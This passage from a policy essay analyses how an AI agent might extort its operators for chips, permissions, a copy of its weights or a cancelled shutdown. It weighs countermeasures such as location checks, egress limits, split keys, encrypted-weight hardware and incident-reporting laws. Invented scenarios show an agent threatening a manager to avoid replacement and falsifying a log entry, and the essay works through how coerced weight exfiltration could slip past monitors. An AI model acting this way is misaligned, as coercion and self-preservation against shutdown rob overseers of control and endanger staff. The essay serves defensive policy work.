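away, because the signal had to go there and back. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply and make a chip seem farther away, but he can't make the signal travel faster. The method fails, however, if he can extract the chip's secret key and have another machine nearby answer for it.

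Researchers have demonstrated the method with H100 chips. According to a Washington Examiner article that supports such checks, they would show which country a chip is in. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

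The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of checking for exported chips. A 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee allows signal-based location checks, on-site inspections, and certification by an American company that all its chips are accounted for. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. The June 2026 text (House Rules Committee, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that reliably verifies whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

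In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland expects the final text to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

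An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and perhaps technically impossible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to install its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays and server data. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia also gave no starting date.

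The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. It is weaker evidence that tracking works against someone trying to defeat it, since most of the 100,000 chips presumably belong to customers with nothing to hide. Nvidia also had a reason to look cooperative, because Congress was investigating its exports and its chief executive was about to testify.

Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises another objection, that a tracking mechanism could give attackers a new way in. Chips that answer outside messages need extra software, which can contain mistakes. Location data would also be sensitive, because it would show where a company keeps its most valuable machines. An AI agent good at hacking might exploit either weakness, which an ordinary smuggler could not easily do.

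### Why neither check would reveal a threat

Identity and location checks show who is using chips and where the chips are. To discover extortion, somebody would have to ask why the customer approved that use.

| How the AI gets its chips | What a customer check finds | What a location check finds |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer reassigns the company's own chips | Nothing, because there is no new customer | The chips are where they should be |
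| The engineer rents chips for the AI | The engineer or his employer | The chips are in the provider's data centre |
| The AI rents chips with extorted money | Possibly a false identity | The chips are in the provider's data centre |

In the second case, the check correctly identifies the customer, but the customer is the victim. A cryptocurrency exchange may learn an extortionist's name when he sells his coins, but a cloud provider would see an engineer with a real name, a valid company card and a plausible use for the chips.

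Customer checks could help most in the third case. An agent has no passport, so it would have to forge one, steal an identity or find a person to act for it.

Location checks would help with coercion only if the agent demanded that somebody physically move chips. An agent usually has no reason to demand this, since it can use chips over a network wherever they are. If a company gave in to such a demand and shipped servers abroad, the check might show the move, but the company could call it an ordinary relocation.

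A provider could also ask why a customer is suddenly renting far more chips than usual. It could telephone a second person at the company, much as a bank calls after an unusual card payment. If 2,000 customers each had one such jump a year and every call took 15 minutes, the calls would take 500 hours a year, which a large provider could manage. Almost every call would concern a legitimate project, but an engineer who had secretly given in to an AI's demand would have to persuade a colleague to confirm the order. The call would not help if the company itself had decided to meet the demand, and at most large customers sixteen extra chips would be too few to prompt one.

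Nobody makes such a call when a developer uses its own chips. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips, which probably makes such projects fairly visible to other governments. But they also list an open research question: how a government could monitor the computing power it already knows about. A government might know who owns a data centre and how much electricity it uses without knowing that one of the jobs running there is a concession to a threat.

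### A ransom collected every day

Renting computing power is most like collecting a ransom when the agent holds the account. Kobayashi had to use his bank card in Tokyo each time he wanted some of the ransom, and an agent that rents chips similarly has to return to the provider for every hour of computing. The provider always knows which machines the agent is using, and it can stop the service remotely, while the Tokyo police had to get an officer to the right cash machine in time.

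If the engineer holds the account, the agent still collects computing power every day, but the records identify the engineer. They help the company only if someone there notices the odd spending and asks him about it. If the company owns the chips, there may be no bill to raise suspicion, and the concession is nearly as hard to notice as leaving Alex switched on.

In all three cases, the payer or the provider can cut off further computing time but cannot recover the hours already used. If the company cuts the agent off after ten days, the agent will already have used 240,000 chip-hours. A model it trained in that time may still exist somewhere else, and the passwords it cracked will work until somebody changes them.

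How soon the agent is discovered also depends on how often someone checks. If the finance department reads the cloud bill once a month, the agent can use 1,000 chips for up to 30 days before anyone questions the charge. An automatic limit of $5,000 a day on new spending would stop the same chips after two and a half hours, but 16 chips would never reach that limit.

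## An AI that demands a copy of its weights: limits on outbound data

An AI agent can move to rented chips only after somebody has copied its weights there. Suppose an agent at an AI developer threatens to publish the company's secrets unless an engineer sends a copy of its weights to an outside server. Alex only needed Kyle to leave it switched on, but this agent needs a very large file to leave the company's network. Someone monitoring outbound traffic could see the transfer, much as police hoped to see Arno Funke pick up his packages.

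For the 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, researchers at the research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts on security and AI. The researchers assumed that the weights of the most capable models took up terabytes of storage and would keep growing, which would make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

### A copy that nobody can recall

Once the file has arrived, the developer is worse off than most people who pay a ransom. The FBI recovered 91% of the Stempel ransom and could count what was missing. A developer that finds its weights on a foreign server and has them erased can't tell whether somebody copied them again first. According to RAND, which cites press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

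Copying the weights also leaves the original in place. If Karstadt had paid Funke, its accounts would have shown the loss, but a developer that gives away a copy still has its model, and its customers notice no difference. An engineer who complies in secret therefore leaves nothing missing for a colleague to discover.

A large model may be easier to pursue than a small one. The NTIA, a US government agency that studied openly published models, says large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal demands to take them down can work. Tracing the delivery would therefore still be useful, because the developer may already know who made the demand but not where the copy is.

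Kyle's company could gain time by leaving Alex on for an afternoon, but a developer should not hand over weights for the same purpose, because if the agent cares about the copy as much as about itself, shutting down the original afterwards no longer deprives it of what it wanted.

### Anthropic's outbound limits

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They included more than 100 security controls, many of them standard practice elsewhere. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes one control as more unusual. It limits how fast data can leave the secure environments where the weights are kept. This outbound data limit, or egress limit, makes the size of the weights an advantage for the defender, because a large transfer stands out from normal traffic and security systems can block it.

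Anthropic called these limits preliminary and hoped to lower them until even an attacker who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights undetected. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the weights might eventually have to move to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection.

The limits were still in place in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls and claimed only that they made copying slower and easier to detect. A security blogger's summary of the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same ten controls but notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six without saying which. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the outbound limits have exceptions.

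In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated, or air-gapped, networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its staff, but these lacked matching physical security. It now plans to run some systems that answer requests in isolated environments "in the near future".

### How long a copy takes

A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it at 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table adds two smaller models.

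| Outbound limit | 1 trillion parameters | 100 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours |

A slower transfer gives the company more time to notice it. Suppose its monitoring has a 5% chance of spotting the transfer on any given day. The largest model would then get out unnoticed more than 99% of the time at 1 gigabit a second, 62% of the time at 10 megabits and less than 1% of the time at 1 megabit. Stopping the transfer late is still worthwhile because an incomplete copy, unlike half a ransom, is probably of little use. But data that has already left stays outside, so the company should add up suspicious traffic over months as well as days.

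The protection is much weaker for small models. At 1 megabit a second and the same 5% chance of detection, the model with 10 billion parameters would escape undetected 95% of the time. The company would have to cut the limit to 10,000 bits a second for that copy to also take 93 days, which is enough to send a 1,000-word answer about every five seconds. RAND expected the most capable models to keep growing, but if developers learn to fit the same abilities into smaller models, a limit that is safe today may become too high.

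Some valuable information is small enough to pass quickly through a limit on outbound data. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier work to the methods that developers use to improve their models. These methods are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can reveal some of them. If an agent demanded a 5,000-word description of a training method, the text would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second limit in about a quarter of a second.

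### Room for ordinary traffic

Any limit has to leave room for the model's answers. A thousand words of English take up about 6,000 bytes, so a service that sends out a billion such answers a day produces 6 terabytes of text, six times the size of the trillion-parameter model. Even the lowest limit that allowed this traffic would let the weights out in four hours.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a way to ease this conflict. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, however they broke in. Text generally compresses much better than weights, so a company that compresses its answers can set a lower limit. If compression made the answers ten times smaller, the four hours would become 40. The paper also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The two would exchange short questions and answers of limited size, and the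 weaker model would write the full text for the user.

The strictest plan builds on RAND's 2024 report, which defined five levels of security. The highest, SL5, should plausibly withstand a top-priority attack by the world's most capable state hackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for a non-profit task force, sets out draft requirements for that level. Weights would be kept in isolated enclaves within a network that has no outside connection. Hardware would cap the traffic leaving each enclave, so the cap would hold even if nobody detected an attempt to copy the weights.

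Thiergart and colleagues say a limit on outbound data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. That makes it better suited to a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research than to one that serves the public. The company can also shrink the outputs, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. Anything too big for the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media under guard, so a large delivery would again need a courier.

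### When the payer controls the limit

An outbound limit is meant to stop a thief who works without the owner's help, but in extortion the owner may cooperate. If the engineer can raise the limit from 1 megabit to 1 gigabit a second, a copy that would have taken 93 days to transfer takes a little over two hours. The monitoring system may record the transfer as approved. Karstadt's couriers could hold on to a package because they were police officers, but here the frightened engineer may control both the weights and the system that monitors them.

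Anthropic included coercion of employees among the attacks it prepared for in 2025. But its ASL-3 standard is not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defined in February 2026 as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An agent seeking a copy of the weights would have strong reason to threaten these people.

The agent is also an insider. Thiergart and colleagues class AI systems that might copy themselves out as a distinct insider threat. They expect defences against foreign spies to help, but their first draft contains no measures specific to such systems. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. That would give the company more chances to notice a coerced transfer, provided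 the searching AI is impartial. The mislabelled transcripts described earlier give some reason to doubt that it would be.

### Several approvers

At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access then expires. A company could apply the same rule to changes in the outbound limit and enforce it with cryptography. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting knowledge of a secret so that no single person can authorise an operation.

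As with permissions, a second approver helps only if the agent cannot frighten both. Adding more keyholders can make matters worse. Suppose three people must each use their part of a key to raise the limit, and each would give in to a threat 20% of the time, independently of the others. All three would give in 0.8% of the time. But people fall ill and go on holiday, so the company gives parts to five people and accepts any three. If the agent threatens all five, at least three will give in 5.8% of the time, about seven times as often, because the agent has more people to try.

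All five key holders also work for the same company. If the agent threatens to destroy years of research, they may agree that releasing the weights is sensible. Split keys won't prevent that if management has decided to give in, though they can stop one frightened engineer from acting alone.

### An alarm outside the company

Like the permission changes described earlier, any increase in the outbound limit could be recorded outside the company. The system that enforces the limit could automatically notify an auditor or a government office whenever anyone raised it.

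A cloud provider that hosts the weights is another candidate, since it can measure traffic on its own machines. But it is also another place where somebody might remove a limit. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies hosting them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* relays Anthropic's similar worry that its exposure grows as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies.

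Nobody can recall the copy, so an alarm after the transfer comes too late to prevent the loss. At 1 gigabit a second, the person notified would have 2.2 hours to read the notice, understand it and stop the transfer, possibly in the middle of the night. The company could instead use hardware that its own staff cannot override to delay every increase in the limit by 72 hours, which would give an outsider time to act.

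The wait would also delay legitimate work. A developer that moved weights to new data centres twice a week would have to wait each time. The outsider would need the power to block a transfer, and some companies will refuse to give an outsider that power over their business. They could reasonably object that he might make mistakes or be threatened himself.

An automatic alarm might deter some demands. Kidnappers often tell families not to call the police, and a family can obey, but an engineer whose system reports every increase in outbound data can truthfully say that he cannot deliver the weights in secret. If the AI believes him, it expects to gain less from a threat and may never make one. But if it does make one, it may carry it out in anger or to make the next victim more cooperative, as Funke set off more bombs after police sent him worthless packages.

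### Chips that keep the weights encrypted

A company could also give up its ability to hand over a usable copy. RAND notes that most work with a model does not require free access to the full weights, so staff can use interfaces that resist copying. Thiergart and colleagues would build protection against copying into the hardware. An AI chip would receive encrypted weights, decrypt them internally, and encrypt them again before the surrounding computer could read anything. Before receiving the weights, the chip would also prove its identity and show that it was running approved software. If the engineer sent the encrypted file to the agent's server, the agent could not use it without the key.

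Chips on sale today do not fully meet this standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some of the protection, and that commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks on the hardware. New security features take years to develop, so a developer that wants them has to involve chip makers early.

Even with better chips, a company would have to decide who holds the keys. If no person could release the weights, a fire or a hardware fault might destroy a model that was expensive to train. RAND cites cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A sensible company would therefore keep a backup and a key to unlock it, and an extortionist would demand those instead. The company could leave part of the backup key with an outsider, who would release it only after confirming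 that the original was lost. This would delay a real recovery, but a company should need its backup much less often than it moves weights between data centres.

### Changing the weights in place

An agent that demands "access to its weights" may want permission to change them rather than a copy, for instance to undo training that it objects to. The weights would stay on the company's machines, so a limit on outbound data would not detect the change. RAND's 2024 report focuses on theft and copying and leaves protection against tampering outside its scope. Anthropic (2026), a policy framework published in June, lists both malicious modification of weights and unauthorised copying as critical safety incidents. Either counts only if it is unauthorised, and a change that an executive has approved under threat may look authorised.

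The company can detect a change by comparing fingerprints of the file, made with a hash function like the one Sander and Ta-Shma used for their list of coins. Changing even one parameter produces a different fingerprint. If an auditor holds the fingerprint of the approved version, the company cannot secretly run an altered one. Anthropic has built a related prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Neither method helps much while a model is in training, when its weights are supposed to change constantly, or if the coerced executive has the altered version approved as an ordinary update.

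This concession can be partly reversed, unlike handing over a copy of the weights. The company can restore an earlier version if it has kept one where neither the agent nor the person under threat can delete it. To choose a clean version, the company has to know when the tampering began, and it loses any legitimate training done after that version was saved. Restoring the weights does not undo what the altered model did in the meantime. If the altered model helped to train its successor, the company would have to check the successor too.

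## Laws that make the payer report: ransom payments and AI incidents

The FBI could follow Colonial Pipeline's ransom because the company had given it the attackers' bitcoin address. Police lack this starting point when a victim pays without telling them, so some governments now require victims to report ransom payments. California, New York and the European Union also have reporting rules for AI incidents, but these are poorly suited to cases where an AI extorts chips or permissions.

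### Why a payer may keep quiet

A company that has paid a ransom may not want its customers to find out or a regulator to ask about its security, and reporting the payment mostly helps future victims. Suppose an Australian company pays A$1 million and thinks a report would give police a 5% chance of recovering half of it, which makes reporting worth A$25,000 to the company. If reporting would also cost it A$100,000 in legal fees, bad publicity and lost customers, it saves A$75,000 by not reporting.

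When victims stay silent, governments also have to guess how large the problem is. The UK Home Office's *Ransomware proposals to increase incident reporting and reduce payments to criminals* lists better intelligence about payments among its aims, so that UK agencies can investigate and disrupt the gangs.

### Three approaches to ransom payments

Since 30 May 2025, Australia has required some businesses to report ransom payments. They must tell the Australian Signals Directorate, a government intelligence agency, within 72 hours of paying a cyber extortionist or learning that someone has paid on their behalf, according to the law firm Thomson Geer. The duty applies to businesses that turn over at least A$3 million a year and to those responsible for critical infrastructure, according to Barry Nilsson's *New mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion reporting*. The report must describe the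 attack, the demand, the payment and any communication with the extortionist.

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) explains that the act covers many organisations in 16 sectors. They will have 24 hours to report a ransom payment and 72 hours to report a serious incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The act also requires them to pass on the payment instructions, including any cryptocurrency address.

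But companies don't have to report until CISA issues a final rule. It published a draft in March 2024 and at one point expected to finish the rule in May 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). It then held more meetings with industry, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) predicted further delay because parts of the government had run out of funding. The target moved to September 2026, and the rule was still pending that month, according to Covington.

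In July 2025, after a 12-week consultation, the UK Home Office (2025) confirmed plans to ban some ransom payments and require advance notice of others. According to Pinsent Masons, public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure would not be allowed to pay, and other businesses would have to tell the government if they intended to pay. Under a separate duty, victims would have to report some ransomware incidents whether or not they paid. Goodwin's *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026) still described these measures as proposals in February 2026.

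| | Australia | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or more, and those responsible for critical infrastructure | Covered organisations in 16 critical sectors | Businesses outside the payment ban |
| When | Within 72 hours of paying | Within 24 hours of paying | Before paying |
| Penalty | Up to A$19,800 | No fixed fine, but CISA can issue a subpoena | Undecided |
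| Status | In force | Waiting for a final rule in September 2026 | Proposed |

The figure for the Australian penalty comes from *Ransomware payment reporting is now in enforcement mode*, a sales document from the IT company All IT Services. According to the document, the government concentrated on education until the end of 2025. There is little public evidence of how many payers comply. In the invented example, the company that stays silent would be A$55,200 better off even if it were sure to be fined A$19,800. The reporting duty probably works best on companies that obey laws anyway, or whose lawyers and insurers refuse to help them hide a payment.

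Governments can also make reporting less risky for victims. The Department of Home Affairs' *Ransomware payment reporting FAQ* explains that Australian officials may use what a victim tells them only for purposes listed in the act. A company has less reason to hide the payment if it doesn't expect its report to lead to a lawsuit.

The British plan lets officials act before the victim pays, but it also leaves a company with locked computers waiting for an answer as the extortionist's deadline approaches. Slaughter and May's *Ransomware reform* notes that consultation respondents worried about penalties "revictimising victims", and that banks wanted to know whether they would be liable for processing an illegal payment.

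### Gifts, services and other benefits

Australia's law also requires companies to report ransoms that aren't paid in money. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Cyber Security (Ransomware Payment Reporting) Rules 2025* (2025) refers to a "payment or benefit", and the Department of Home Affairs' *Factsheet ransomware payment reporting* lists gifts and services as examples. If a hacker locked a company's files and demanded the use of 1,000 chips, and the company complied, it would have to report the deal even though it paid no money.

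This reporting duty comes close to what a law on AI extortion would need, because it starts when the payer gives something up, regardless of what harm follows. But it probably would not apply to an AI's own demand. The demand has to come from an "extorting entity", a term lawmakers presumably meant for people and organisations, and it has to follow a cyber security incident. An agent that threatens its manager with information it had permission to read may not have caused such an incident.

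### What California and New York count as an AI incident

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, meaning those that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment brought New York's definitions almost word for word into line with California's, as a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes clear. In both states, a developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

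- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes or copying, if somebody dies or suffers injury as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- deception by a model against its developer, to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

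Extortion appears in both laws only in the definition of a catastrophic risk. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, for instance because a model has committed extortion without meaningful human oversight. An agent that extorts 16 chips falls far short of this. Even if the cost of the chips counted as lost property, at $2 an hour each, the total would take more than 3,500 years to reach $1 billion.

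The deception clause is therefore the only one that can apply when nobody has suffered harm. It covers only deception against the developer, not against most of the companies that use AI. If the Summit Bridge experiment had been real, Summit Bridge would have been the developer's customer. If Alex had lied to Summit Bridge's staff, the developer would have had nothing to report under this clause and might never have heard about the lie.

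Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out that the reporting duty applies to frontier developers of any size. But both laws penalize only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

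### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it get an agreed way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A separate chapter covers the most advanced models. Its drafters expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The code covers more kinds of harm than the American laws. BCLP's *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists reporting deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code also covers serious damage to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a company must report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

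Signatories also promise to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, because evidence is easy to lose or overwrite. These records could preserve a threatening message or evidence of a changed permission even if no report is due. Under the code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that regulators will always treat it that way.

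### One invented threat under three sets of rules

Suppose a large AI developer operates in California, New York and the EU and has signed the code. On Monday, 1 March 2027, one of its agents tells a manager that it will publish the company's research plans unless she cancels its replacement, gives it 16 chips and lets it email people outside the company. The agent had permission to read the plans. She agrees to everything. At 9 a.m. on Thursday she tells the head of security, who cuts off the agent's access and shuts it down before it can publish anything. Nobody has been harmed, and three days of computing have cost the company about $2,300.

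In California, the developer would probably not have to report this. The agent left its weights alone and caused no injury, and the damage is far below $1 billion. It coerced the manager with an open threat and deceived no one. The same reasoning applies in New York. In Europe, the nearest category is a serious cybersecurity breach, but the agent used only files it was allowed to read and permissions the manager had granted.

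Suppose the agent also wrote a false entry in the company's log, saying that the new permissions were for an approved project. The agent would then have deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but the developer would still have to decide whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law seems better read as requiring a report, because an agent that can extort permissions and falsify the log could use the same methods to do something much worse. But the wording would let a company that didn't want to report argue that 16 chips and an email account are harmless.

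| | Open threat only | Threat and false log entry | Report due, if the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no report | Deception clause, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | 19 March, 15 days after discovery |
| New York | Probably no report | The same clause | 9 a.m. on 7 March, after 72 hours |
| EU code | Probably no report | Possibly a serious cybersecurity breach | 9 March, after five days |

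The deadlines also depend on when the reporting period starts. If the company investigates for two weeks, it might claim that it did not "discover" an incident until 18 March, which would move California's deadline to 2 April. New York leaves less room for this. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating.

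These results would be the same if the manager had granted only one of the three demands. The American definitions depend on what the model did and what harm followed, not on whether the company called off a shutdown, handed over chips or granted a permission. Even a copy of the weights would not trigger the weights clause unless somebody died or was injured, although the European code might treat the copy as a serious breach.

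New York nearly had a broader rule. An earlier draft from the New York State Senate counted a model's unrequested actions and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls as safety incidents if they clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not occurred. National Law Review lists the same failure of controls in its summary of the act before the 2026 rewrite. The manager's surrender might well have counted as such a failure.

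The rewritten act does let the state's new AI office add reporting requirements. The office could perhaps require developers to report any compute, permission or delay in shutdown that a model obtained by a threat. Such a rule would resemble Australia's and would cover the manager's case without anyone having to argue that the case posed a catastrophic risk.

A large developer may also have to mention such a case indirectly, because both states require regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a model's internal use. Both also forbid materially misleading statements about these risks. A company that had assessed the agent's behaviour could not honestly tell officials that its agents had never got around its safeguards. But a summary that arrives three months later would do little to help stop an agent that is still running.

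Outsiders cannot yet tell how often California developers report. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first public summary of incidents, and New York's first is due a year later. Both summaries will be anonymous and combine all cases, so readers may not be able to tell whether any case involved a threat.

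### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An outside evaluator working inside an AI company would not need to wait for a report. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit such evaluators. The pledges do not show that any evaluator has started work, or that evaluators will be allowed to read permission logs and talk to staff in private. An evaluator would need both kinds of access to discover extortion.

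Suppose an evaluator reads a random tenth of all permission changes. A single extorted change has a 10% chance of being among them, but if the agent needs ten changes, the evaluator has a 65% chance of reading at least one. The evaluator may still miss the extortion, since the manager in the invented case could give a harmless explanation. An evaluator who also asks staff whether an agent has ever threatened them might learn more, because the manager could confide in someone who doesn't control her career.

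The evaluator would also need to be able to tell somebody outside the company. SB 53 protects some employees who go to the authorities, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation. A company could end its contract with an evaluator who went to the state, and other evaluators would notice. A law could forbid this, or an independent fund could pay evaluators so that they did not depend on the company's goodwill.

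An agent might threaten an evaluator too. Evaluators could reduce this risk by using computers that the agent can't reach and by working in changing pairs, so that the agent wouldn't know whom to threaten. These precautions cost more, and each extra person who can read a laboratory's private records might leak them.

### Reports that come late or not at all

In the invented case, New York would learn about the agent six days after it made its threat. That would be far too late if the agent had obtained a copy of the weights. The delay would matter less for continued operation or rented chips, because the company could still cut those off. Money is an intermediate case. The FBI seized most of Colonial's bitcoin 30 days after the payment, but it had known about the attack from the start.

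The UK government's *Incident reporting* says that help with cyberattacks arrives late because victims have 72 hours to tell their regulator, which only then informs the National Cyber Security Centre. An AI office might receive reports in time but be unable to act on them. The American laws require officials to review incident reports but do not give them the power to order an agent shut down.

The law could instead require a developer to notify an outsider before giving in to an AI's demand, as Britain proposes for ransoms. This would suit large, irreversible concessions, such as handing over a copy of the weights. It would work much less well if an agent were trying to stop a shutdown scheduled for five o'clock, since it could demand an answer within minutes.

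Reporting may also provoke the agent to carry out its threat. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but an agent that reads the company's email might see a draft. The company could report by telephone instead, or cut off the agent's access first. The 72 hours allowed for reporting can delay a report, but they also give the company time to take these precautions, so a shorter deadline would not always be safer.

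A reporting duty can give an extortionist a second threat. If the manager hides her first concession and the company therefore misses a reporting deadline, the agent can also threaten to reveal the failure to report. Criminals can make the same threat against a business that has secretly paid a ransom. A grace period for victims who come forward late would weaken the threat, though some companies might then wait to report until they feared exposure.

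The developer has the duty to report, but in the invented case only the manager knows about the threat. Until she tells someone, the company may not have legally discovered anything. If the agent had threatened the chief executive, the person with the most to hide would decide whether to report. Similarly, an engineer under threat may control the system that monitors outgoing data.

Her colleagues could report the threat without her. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it protects those employees if they go to the state's attorney general. An engineer who only noticed 16 chips missing from the scheduler might not qualify. He could still use California's public reporting system if he learned about the threat and believed that it met the state's definition.
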